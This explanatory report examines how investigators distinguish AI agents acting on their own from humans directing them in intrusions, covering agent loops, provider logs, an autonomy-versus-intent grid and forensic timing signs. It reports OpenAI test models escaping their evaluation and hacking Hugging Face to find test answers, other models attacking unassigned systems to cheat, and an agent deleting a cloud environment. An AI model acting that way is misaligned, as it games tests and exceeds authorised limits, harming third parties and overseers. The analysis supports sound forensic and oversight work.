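# Distinguishing autonomous AI operation from humans directing AI tools

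## How does an AI agent carry out an intrusion, and who can see it?

An intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. For decades, intruders typed commands themselves or ran scripts, which are programs that follow steps written in advance. An AI agent, which is software built around a language model, can now work out the steps as it goes. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign of this sort in 2025. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When activity looks machine-driven, investigators want to know how much the AI did without human input between steps (its execution autonomy) and who or what chose the goal and the target (the origin of intent). The evidence on both questions is scattered among several organisations because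 of how an agent works.

### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) defines it. It cannot open a file, run a command or carry anything over from one request to the next. Those abilities come from the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses that programmers use for ordinary work. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a model becomes an agent only inside such infrastructure, because it has no loop of its own. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a new instruction for each. The person or group that starts and runs it is the operator.

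Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's harness, which he helps to build. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which uses the output to produce its next response. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's documentation, and the model first requests the existing file. One human message can set off hundreds of tool calls.

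Each request to the model includes the conversation so far, so a single request from late in a session can contain the original instruction and every earlier command and result. Codex condenses the history once it grows too long, so the early part may survive only in shortened form. Codex also includes in the prompt the rules for when the model must ask the user before running a command. An investigator who has the prompts can therefore read what the operator asked for, and can often tell whether the operator had set the harness to wait for a person's approval.

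### The stages of an intrusion

Incident responders, the specialists whom organisations call in after a breach, usually describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages. The attacker looks for targets, learns which of their computers are reachable from outside, and gets into one. This first foothold tends to carry few access rights, so the attacker tries to gain more, ideally those of an administrator. The attacker uses these rights to move to other machines on the same network, finds the valuable data, and copies it out. In practice, attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones.

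That sequence is not specific to AI, but it suits an agent loop because each stage breaks down into small tasks, and the result of each task determines what makes sense next. A script copes badly with results its author did not foresee. A person reads the output and adapts, and an agent loop allows for the same kind of adaptation each time it calls the model. The target may receive identical commands in all three cases.

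The choice of target can come before the victim's systems record anything. A company that finds an intruder on its servers has no log of any conversation in which someone named it as the target.

### Who holds the traces

The attacked organisation can see its own logs and network traffic, files the intruder left behind, and the activity of its user accounts. It can give this victim-side evidence to responders or police without waiting for an order from anyone. The evidence often shows in detail what happened, but Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that it does not identify the company whose model was used, the session, or the account behind it.

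Attack traffic often comes from a rented machine, and the hosting company has a customer on file and may keep connection records. To obtain this information, police normally need a subpoena, warrant or other legal process in the country where the company operates. An agent that relies on a model in the cloud also contacts the provider's servers at every step of its reasoning, and network companies may see those connections. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 14 expert interviews, rates them highly as a sign of agents at work, and one interviewee called watching for them "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But according to the same study, legitimate developers now produce so much of this traffic that only unusual scale or timing stands out. The connections are also encrypted, so an observer on the network can tell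 that a machine contacted a model but not what the exchange was about.

The model provider, the company that serves or runs the model, usually has the richest record. Provider-side evidence consists of prompts, outputs, account details and tool calls. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call to the model. The provider cannot directly see what the agent does in the world. It has the command that the model asked for and whatever output the harness sent back, and the operator's own software can rewrite that material before it reaches the provider. Even so, the provider's records are where an investigator can hope to find the instruction that started the activity.

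That hope depends on how long the provider keeps the prompts, and the rules changed several times in 2026. By default, Anthropic deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its usage policy and complying with the law, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. In June, Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for its most capable models, which its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) presents as part of its safety work. Business customers with confidential data objected. By September the company had changed course, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A new system will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use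 Fable 5.1 with no retention. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in August. It does not keep eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

For such customers, the operator may hold the only copy of the prompts. If the operator is the attacker, this is close to the worst case for an investigation. Willing notes that some of the misuse Anthropic gave as its reason for retention involved stolen credentials of business customers. In those cases the account holder is also a victim, and may not know that its own storage contains evidence.

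Police get provider records through legal process, on fairly clear terms. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before the company's American arm discloses account data, and a warrant or equivalent for content, meaning prompts and responses. An Irish company handles users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and answers to orders under Irish law, and police elsewhere generally have to go through treaties or other channels between governments. On a valid request, the American company preserves data for 90 days and can extend that by another 90. Without a request, the records may be deleted in the normal course of business, so they may be gone if a victim discovers an intrusion two months late. The company also tells users about a demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the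 circumstances are exceptional. Victims don't have these police powers, but a victim who sues can serve a civil subpoena, for which OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure.

Police are using these channels more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account data and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in the second half of 2025. These figures cover requests of every kind, and intrusions may be a small part of them.

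Under the policy, a request to the American company must contain "sufficient information to unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". After a machine-driven intrusion, the victim's logs do not identify the account, which is what the investigator is trying to find. Police could instead submit a piece of text and ask which account produced it, if the company can search that way. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025) asked what OpenAI can search for when a warrant names no account, how far back it can search, and how much effort that takes. A provider that can search by text could connect a victim's evidence to a customer within hours.

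Payment records are less detailed but easier to get. OpenAI counts payment information and transaction history as account data, so a subpoena can be enough to obtain them. Banks, card companies and hosting firms hold matching records. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for forensic work on AI systems, notes that providers typically retain usage and billing records, and a promise to delete prompts does not necessarily cover them. A bill can show that an account used a model heavily on the night of an intrusion, but not what it was used for.

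That leaves the operator's own machine, where the harness runs. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal-assistant agent, on a virtual computer. They saved a copy of the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see what the action had left behind. The most useful evidence was the session transcripts, which hold the user's messages, the model's tool calls with their results, and some of its reasoning. Deleting a session only renamed the file. The settings showed which model was in use, and the stored keys could link the machine to an account at a provider, a link the victim lacks.

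An investigator first has to get hold of the machine, by search warrant or with the operator's cooperation, and an operator abroad may be out of reach. The transcripts are also incomplete, because several leading providers return only summaries of the model's reasoning and OpenClaw does not store the full text in the model's context at a given moment. OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs for only 24 hours. An investigator cannot settle a doubtful point by running the agent again, since Gruber and Hilgert stress that identical inputs need not produce identical traces.

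### Models on the operator's own hardware

Provider records exist only for hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download and run them. When operators run a model themselves, every prompt stays on their own computers. They have no account with a model company, which therefore has no log of their activity, and Bollinger and colleagues observe that there is also no billing relationship and no third party watching. The harness needs little change to use a self-run model. Bolin explains that the address to which Codex sends its prompts is a setting that can point to any compatible server.

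Prompts can remain on the computer where a model runs. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three widely used programs for running models at home (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on Windows and Linux, and recovered plain-text prompt histories and logs of which models had run. He assumed favourable conditions, in which the investigator has full access to the device and the suspect takes no advanced measures to hide anything. He also studied programs for running and chatting with models on a single workstation, which is quite different from an agent working on other people's networks.

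Some arrangements fall between these two. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI offer access to openly published models over the internet, but still tie calls to an account. An operator who rents a bare server and installs a model on it leaves a rental record with the hosting company, but no log of prompts at a model provider.

It is hard to say how often attackers run their own models. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators prefer hosted models, because these are the most capable and the easiest to use, and they cite recent incidents as proof. The argument is plausible, but the incidents are weaker proof than they look, because providers can only report misuse of the models they serve, and an intrusion with a self-run model would produce no such report. Cost is better evidence. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues described models that run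 on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart", and a cybersecurity director put the minimum for top-level systems at eight to sixteen specialised processors. That expense would stop a hobbyist but hardly deter a state agency. Operators with harmful aims have a further reason to run their own models, because others have modified openly available models to remove their safeguards. In an analysis cited in the same study, such models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts as published and 80% after modification.

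### Actions and instructions

Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. The affected party can watch and interact with the agent but cannot see the model calls or the account. The provider can see both, but not the outside events that prompted the calls. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had contained the attack and OpenAI had separately noticed something wrong in its own tests before the two investigations were connected. Investigators can bridge the gap in a single case using platform records, payment trails and court orders, but Chocron and colleagues object that this takes a new investigation across several organisations every time. They propose planting a distinctive piece of content where the agent will read it, then asking the provider which account's prompts contained it within a narrow span of time. This requires a provider that keeps logs and is willing to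 search them, and they exclude self-run models from the start.

Investigators can learn something about execution autonomy from victim-side evidence, because the victim has a record of the actions, their order and their timing. They can learn almost nothing from it about the origin of intent. The prompts show whether a person named a target, but only the provider and the operator have them, or only the operator if the model is self-run.

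## What does it mean to say that an AI acted on its own?

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own, The Korea Times reported. Yet the company had gone to the police believing that humans had hacked it with the help of AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because "on its own" can refer to carrying out the steps of the attack or to choosing the victim. The company's evidence suggested that an AI had carried out the steps, but it did not show whether someone had directed the AI to attack Hugging Face. The company assumed that someone had.

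Research on AI agents mostly grades how independently an agent carries out the steps of a task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "operator" steers the work throughout, a narrower meaning than the person or group that starts and runs an agent. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable model can still run with a person approving each step. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns who approves actions and where the checkpoints are, from agency, which concerns how far the actions reach and whether anyone can undo them. Neither framework separately measures who chose the target.

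Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that puts the two questions on a single scale. At the low end an agent does exactly what a human requests, and at the high end it "makes its own decisions about what to do and how to do it". That is good enough for studying programmers at work, but in an intrusion a person may decide what to do while a model decides how to do it, so investigators need a separate axis for each.

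### The grid

The rows below show execution autonomy, rising from top to bottom. The columns show the origin of intent, reduced to the choice of target.

| | A person chose or approved the target | The AI agent chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| A person performs the steps or wrote them in advance | Script; AI-assisted attack | Almost empty |
| An AI agent performs most steps, and its operator can step in | Human-directed, AI-executed attack | Agent with a broad task that picks an unauthorised target |
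| An AI agent performs the steps, and its operator has lost control or gone away | Agent that keeps to the target it was given | Agent that moves on to new targets |

A script belongs at the top of the table even though it runs without anyone at the keyboard. Its author made every decision before it started, and no AI takes part, so it has no execution autonomy. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can hit victims its author has never heard of, but it follows a rule that a person wrote. An AI-assisted attack belongs in the same cell because a human still does the work, perhaps asking a chatbot to explain an error message or draft an email.

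The human-directed, AI-executed attack is one row down. Anthropic placed its 2025 espionage case in this category. Human operators chose the targets, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the work by the company's estimate. In the next cell to the right, someone gives an agent a broad task and the agent attacks a system that nobody specified. This is an undirected AI attack, even if the operator is nearby.

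The top right cell is almost empty because a person who asks a model which company to attack, and then attacks the one it suggests, has approved the target.

In the bottom row, the operator's absence raises execution autonomy but does not change the origin of intent. If someone names a victim, starts an agent and is arrested an hour later, the agent is still working on a target that a human chose. The case moves to another column only if the agent goes after someone else. Absence also differs from loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Bollinger and colleagues, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An operator who has stopped watching can look again and switch the agent off.

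*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. At its highest level of autonomy, a system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. An investigator asks the narrower question of how much oversight there was during the incident, and an agent can operate without any simply because nobody was checking.

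### Measuring execution autonomy

The simplest measure is the share of actions that the AI carried out, which is the sort of figure Anthropic gave for the espionage campaign. Another counts the points at which a human had to decide something. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on AI agents in chemistry, expresses this as a rate:

R = (number of mandatory human gates) / (number of consequential decisions)

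A gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person. If R is 1, the agent waits at every decision that matters, and if R is 0 it never has to wait.

Time between human inputs is a third measure. In Claude Code, Anthropic tracks how long the model works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a better model may finish the same job sooner and so appear less autonomous.

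It also matters whether a person approves an action before it happens or reviews it afterwards. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking each step to watching for trouble.

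These measures can give very different results for the same operation. Suppose an intruder sets an agent to work against a company for ten hours. The agent carries out 180 of the 200 actions, and the intruder types the other 20 in a single five-minute burst when the agent gets stuck. Ten decisions are consequential, such as which company to attack, which account to use and which files to copy, and the agent has to wait for the intruder at eight of them.

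The AI took 90% of the actions but made only 20% of the decisions that mattered (R = 0.8). The median gap between human inputs is seconds, because most of them came in that one burst, but the longest gap might be three hours. A press release could therefore describe the attack as 90% autonomous, a defence lawyer for the AI company could say that a human made four out of five decisions, and both would be accurate.

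The AI's share of the actions depends on how investigators count them. If one of the agent's 180 actions was a scan of 1,000 network addresses, counting each address separately would raise the AI's share from 90% to 98%, with no change in what happened. R also depends on when the approvals take place. If the intruder reviewed the same eight decisions only after the agent had acted on them, R would fall from 0.8 to zero. Review after the fact still has some value when the action can be undone, as with an edit to a draft, but the theft of a file can't be undone.

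People can also approve an agent's actions without considering them. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected that some actions would go through only because the people supervising the agent had grown lazy. An operator who clicks "yes" eight times without reading gets the same R as one who thinks carefully about each choice.

Suppose that in the same example the agent, not the intruder, had picked the company. The share of actions would stay at 90%, and R would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Only one decision in ten would pass from the intruder to the agent, but the attack would go from human-directed to undirected. No measure of execution autonomy can replace evidence about who chose the target.

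Even an AI provider may struggle to measure how much humans are involved. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions when customers connect their own software to its models. For that traffic, it had Claude classify individual tool calls, and Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none, but was nearly always correct when it found no human involved. Anthropic also could not tell real activity from tests. The tool calls with the highest average autonomy score (8.3 out of 10) involved credential theft in simulated attacks, known as "red team" work, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were evaluations of this kind.

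### Cools and Shea-Blymyer on the Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test to find the test's answers, two academics gave The Korea Times nearly opposite interpretations. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, and the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. According to OpenAI, those instructions called for "complex attack paths". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity research fellow at Georgetown University, called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" and pointed to the agent's apparently independent decision to target Hugging Face.

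The dispute between Cools and OpenAI is about the other axis, since they largely agree about the steps. Cools did not suggest that anyone at OpenAI carried out the intrusion by hand, and the company described models getting onto the internet without human direction.

Cools had his facts right, and later disclosures supported him further. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, confirms that the company disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the model's true capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, a human decision that was not public when Cools spoke. These decisions made the intrusion possible, but none of them selected Hugging Face. The phrase "complex attack paths" is an instruction about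 method. According to the July statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models inferred, once they were online, that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions. So the system followed instructions in the kind of activity it carried out, but not in its choice of target.

Shea-Blymyer is right that the agents chose the target, but "self-directed" goes too far, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (Breunig, 2026) quotes a reconstruction by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which an agent gets an impossible task, gets stuck, and starts looking for ways to cheat. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, told NPR that nobody had told the models to cheat and that they "didn't care". Whether or not a model can care, the lack of authorisation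 is enough to put the case in the right-hand column. Shea-Blymyer was also right to add "as far as we can tell", since the evidence on the target at that point was OpenAI's own account.

Breunig makes a version of Cools's point that is harder to fit into the grid. AI companies deliberately train their models to be persistent, proactive and good at working with other agents, and the attack required those qualities. On this view, humans contributed to the intent long before anyone wrote a prompt, and in the sense that matters for responsibility, they did. But if training counts as choosing the target, then every act of every AI is human-directed and the column is useless. It is better to keep the question narrow and judge responsibility on wider grounds. A company can be answerable for an attack on a target it never chose, and Cools's worry that talk of rogue AI takes pressure off OpenAI does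 not depend on showing that a human picked the victim.

The case's row is less certain than its column. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi reconstructs a timeline in which OpenAI took about a week to realise that its model was responsible, and blames a total lack of oversight. If that is right, the operator could have stepped in but was not watching, which puts the case on the border between the middle and bottom rows.

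Other agents have picked targets outside their task, at least in tests. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by thezvi, relays results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The most common form of cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models, was attacking a system other than the target. This is a second-hand summary of test behaviour, but it suggests that cases in the right-hand column will not remain rare.

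### Between accident and misuse

The practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed on this subject for their June 2026 study doubted that anyone could sort cases so neatly. One of them, a cybersecurity professional, said he had carried out every offensive action through machines, even before language models, so he could not say where a human acting alone ends and a human with an AI begins. He thought this blend might become the normal way of working. An AI safety researcher distinguished accidents, in which a system causes harm that nobody intended, from offences, in which someone uses it as a weapon. He expected many real incidents to fall in between, where a person assigns a broad task and the agent carries it out by methods nobody requested or authorised.

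Weeks later, the Hugging Face intrusion closely fitted that description. The match is to the researcher's credit, though the chapter rests on only three interviewees, who spoke when there was no confirmed case to check their views against. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, used a phrase that joins the two categories.

A cybersecurity researcher in the same group made a more radical objection, that investigators can detect only behaviour, not goals. Another of the three added that science has not established whether AI systems have goals in the way humans do. The second axis withstands these objections because origin of intent concerns facts such as whether a person typed a company's name into a prompt, not the AI's private purposes. An investigator with the provider's or the operator's records can look up such facts.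 The first objection does hold for anyone working from the victim's logs alone.

Broad instructions make it harder to tell whether a human approved an action, even when the full prompt is available. If a security firm tells an agent to test "our systems and anything connected to them" and the agent breaks into a supplier, honest readers may disagree about whether the firm approved that target. Real cases don't divide sharply into approved and unapproved actions.

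Harm can also occur without a change of target. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was supposed to make routine changes but instead deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage. People had authorised the agent to work on that system but had not authorised the method, so the incident belongs in the left-hand column even though no human wanted the result.

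Misuse and accident can follow one another in the same operation. A criminal may direct an agent to attack one company, and the agent may find a password there and use it to break into a second company that the criminal never mentioned. It makes sense to place each victim on the grid separately, because the second company's investigators would otherwise look for a motive that no one had.

Nobody knows how many intrusions belong in each cell. The cybersecurity professional told Bollinger and colleagues that teams that monitor company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to their immediate job of stopping the attack.

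## How do incident responders tell a person at the keyboard from a script?

Long before AI agents existed, incident responders distinguished malicious activity by a person typing commands live inside the compromised system, which they call hands-on-keyboard activity, from activity by a script. Secureworks' *Hands On Keyboard*, a guide to one of the security company's detection tools, makes the same distinction between manual activity and "scripted commands". The tool scores what happens on a machine over a set period, rather than searching for a single telltale command, and raises an alert when the combination looks like a person at work, so its result is a probability.

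Judging whether a person or a script was at work gave responders a first idea of how the intrusion ran and whether anyone had picked the victim. Automated attacks mostly sweep the internet for any machine with a weak password. A person's time is limited, so an intruder who spends an afternoon on one company's network probably wants something there.

### Signs of a person

People make typing errors and correct them. CounterCraft, a company that sets up decoy systems to observe attackers, watched intruders who were clearly working from a prepared list of commands. The commands alone would have looked like a program's, but typos showed that the intruders were entering them by hand. The errors also suggested a QWERTY keyboard, a much weaker clue because much of the world uses that layout.

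People also pause to read a command's output before typing the next command, and the pause tends to be longer when there is more output.

A person at the keyboard chooses each step based on what they have found. The security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* includes a timeline of a criminal group's intrusion at a law firm. The intruder started a file-transfer program, the firewall blocked it, and ten seconds later the intruder had opened Google Drive instead. A simple script would have stopped or repeated the failed step. John Shier, an adviser at the security company Sophos, told SC Media that highly skilled attackers prefer to work by hand because it lets them react to unexpected problems.

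### Signs of a script

Scripts tend to act at fixed intervals, issue identical commands on every machine and continue after failures. *22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) gives a clear example. Jiminez, a student intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, ran a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what intruders do. On 23 May 2026 something logged in with a weak password and, within 22 seconds, gave itself lasting access, changed the administrator's password and surveyed the machine.

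Jiminez judged the intrusion to be automated because he saw no hesitation or exploration, and because the visitor reconnected every few minutes and issued the same commands in the same order with the same timing. The repetition is the better evidence. A person could also finish in 22 seconds by pasting in a prepared block of commands, but would have little reason to spend the day breaking into a machine they had already taken over.

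Honeypot operators have turned such signs into rules. *Cowrie Honeypot Analysis* (wjmccann, 2017) describes a tool that classed a session as a bot if it contained too many commands for its duration. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* examines how long sessions lasted, how many commands they contained and which command came last, using about three years of data from six honeypots.

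Attackers adapt to these rules. A cybersecurity professional told Bollinger and colleagues that once attackers realised perfectly regular timing gave them away, they began to randomise it, and defenders then tried to recognise the randomising algorithms. Exploring a machine doesn't prove that a person is at the keyboard either. *Reconnaissance First* (Cann, 2026) documents a bot whose author had scripted it to be cautious. It logged in, carefully surveyed the machine's hardware and left without installing anything.

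### Working hours

Over months, a group's activity can also show when its members sleep, take weekends and go on holiday. The security company FireEye used such patterns in a 2014 report on a group it called APT28. Program files usually carry a timestamp showing when they were built. FireEye found that the group had built over 96% of its malware samples between Monday and Friday, and more than 89% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in UTC+4, then Moscow's time zone. Many of the files also had Russian language settings. In 2018 American prosecutors charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service with hacking that the security industry attributes to this group, which supports the inference that its members worked in Russia.

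Working hours can suggest a time zone but not a country, since Dubai, Baku and Tbilisi all share the time zone in FireEye's analysis. Offsets also change. Moscow used that one all year only from 2011 to 2014, but the samples went back to 2007. Groups that work shifts or serve clients abroad may not keep local office hours. Attackers who know that investigators check the timing of activity can edit timestamps or work at night, and a group that wants to look foreign has good reason to. The analysis also needs a lot of data, because a single night's intrusion can't reveal a working week.

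### Vendors' figures on speed and human involvement

The best-known measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time between first access and the move to other machines on the network. CrowdStrike publishes a yearly average for criminal groups, excluding state spies. The table shows this average alongside the share of the company's detections that involved no malware.

| Year | Average breakout time | Detections without malware |
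|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | 62% |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 71% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 75% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 79% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 82% |

The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the latest change in average breakout time as a 65% increase in speed, which means the average fell by 40%. In the foreword, the company's chief executive credits AI with shortening the path from first access to damage. AI may be part of the reason, but the average had already fallen by 14 minutes between 2021 and 2022, before AI agents can have played much of a role.

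Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Google Cloud, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial infection, so the hand-off happens automatically and the 22 seconds doesn't measure how fast a person reacts. These hand-offs are also fairly rare. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports them in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

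Figures for the share of intrusions with a person at the keyboard are less reliable. The malware-free share in the table is usually used as a substitute. LiveAction, a network-monitoring company, quotes CrowdStrike's 2022 report as finding that 62% of attacks consisted of "non-malware, hands-on-keyboard activity". CrowdStrike now gives the same 62% as the malware-free share for 2021, so it seems to have treated the two as the same. They differ because a script can use a computer's built-in tools without any malware, and a person can install malware by hand.

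CrowdStrike's yearly threat-hunting report used to count only interactive intrusions, its term for hands-on-keyboard attacks. These rose by 27% in the year to June 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The next edition added automated attacks to the count, and the total rose by only about 4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) rightly warns against putting the two numbers on one chart. The numbers don't show whether hands-on-keyboard attacks became more or less common.

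All these numbers are vendors' counts. Each company sees only its own customers and cases, chooses its own definitions and sells protection against the threats it counts. The totals also depend on whether a company counts signals or alerts. CrowdStrike's threat hunters pick out more than 14 million suspicious signals a day but send customers only about 36,000 alerts a year, roughly one for every 140,000 signals, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026).

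### Where an AI agent fits

Human attackers had already blurred the distinction between person and script. Security Management reports CrowdStrike's view that sophisticated groups increasingly mix automation with hands-on work. Responders could often split such an intrusion into phases, such as a script that got in and a person who took over an hour later. They can't split an AI agent's intrusion this way, because throughout it the agent adapts like a person and can run unattended like a script.

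Suppose a company in Hamburg finds these entries in the log of a file server, early on a Sunday in June:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Log in with an employee's account | Accepted |
| 02:14:10 | List the shared folders | 400 names |
| 02:14:13 | Open "Contract" | No such folder |
| 02:14:16 | Open "Contracts" | Access denied |
| 02:14:20 | Open "Contracts backup" | 212 files |
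| 02:14:23 | Copy the nine files about one supplier | Done |

Several of the traditional signs point to a person. The intruder entered the wrong folder name and then the right one, which looks like a typing slip. When the server refused access, the intruder tried another folder that might hold the same documents. The intruder copied nine of 212 files, which suggests an interest in one supplier, whereas a crude script would have taken everything.

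The timing, however, suggests a script, because the gaps between commands last three or four seconds regardless of how much there is to read. Someone who could skim ten folder names a second would need 40 seconds to read the list, yet the next command came after three. The hour doesn't settle the question, since 02:14 on Sunday in Hamburg is 08:14 on Sunday in Beijing. The commands could have come from a script or from someone abroad who works weekends.

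Suppose four servers show a login in the same second, followed by different commands on each. The simultaneous logins suggest a script, since one person can't type on four machines at once, but the different commands suggest one or more people.

A very elaborate script might have produced the log, but its author would have had to foresee the folder names and the refusal. Four people working together would all have had to read impossibly fast. An AI agent accounts for the log more easily, because a language model can process 400 names within seconds and can also get a name slightly wrong. That doesn't prove there was an agent, because an intruder who had copied the folder list on an earlier visit could have read it days before and prepared the whole sequence, including the mistaken name. Researchers have begun to measure the timing of AI agents' actions and to look for signs specific to language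 models, neither of which the old criteria cover.

The vendors' definitions have the same problem. CrowdStrike, as quoted in the telecoms publication The Fast Mode, defines an interactive intrusion as one where an adversary "actively interacts with and executes actions on a host". An AI agent meets that description. But the article is written as if a human were behind every attack, and CrowdStrike describes interactive intrusions as "direct human-driven attacks". If an agent's intrusion leaves traces like those in Hamburg, it may well be counted in the statistics as a person's work.

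A patient search through one company's files is also less of a sign than it used to be that somebody chose that company. A human intruder has limited attention, but an agent can search hundreds of companies just as patiently at once, including some that its operator has never heard of.

### Why nobody writes it down

A security team with the Hamburg log has to lock the employee's account and isolate the servers whether a person or a program produced the log. This explains the missing records that a cybersecurity professional described to Bollinger and colleagues. Another interviewee, a software engineer who builds AI products, thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended treating agents like human attackers.

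That advice is sensible for containment, but it makes it harder to learn later how common AI intrusions are or what they look like. The professional who described the missing records also said that, at the level of single actions, AI-driven attacks had not looked significantly different from human-directed ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with the missing records. If teams don't record which attacks involved AI, they have no reliable set of cases to compare, and they would miss the AI-driven attacks that resemble human ones. The same gap makes it hard to interpret his observation that AI-driven attacks are not overwhelming security teams.

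Bollinger and colleagues conclude that the evidence needed to test any behavioural method does not yet exist at scale, and they want security teams to start recording signs of AI. Their claim that teams do not already do this comes from one interviewee, but at least one large company keeps a related count. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does. A lead is only a signal worth checking, and many of these presumably come from customers' own AI tools. CrowdStrike says the increase makes malicious activity harder to tell from expected AI behaviour.

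Labelling a lead this way is probably easiest when the agent runs on the customer's computer, where monitoring software can identify which program issued a command. An intruder's agent usually runs somewhere else, so the victim sees only the commands that arrive.

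## What can speed and rhythm of activity show?

Log entries almost always include a time, so a victim can examine timing without help from an AI provider. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was involved when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system and wrote that such tools work "at machine speed". Anthropic had also pointed to request rates in its 2025 espionage case.

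Speed is weak evidence of autonomous AI operation, because people have attacked computers with fast automated tools for decades. The speed, spacing and daily rhythm of actions are mainly useful for ruling out explanations. A thousand commands in one second can't come from someone typing, but they could come from a script or from an AI agent that has launched one. A slow pace doesn't rule out a person, a script or an agent.

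| Measure | People typing | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate (most actions in a short interval) | A few commands a minute each | Thousands a second | One step every few seconds, or a script's rate if the agent launches a script |
| Sustained rate (average over hours or days) | Falls as people tire, unless others take over | Steady | Steady while the model and tools respond |
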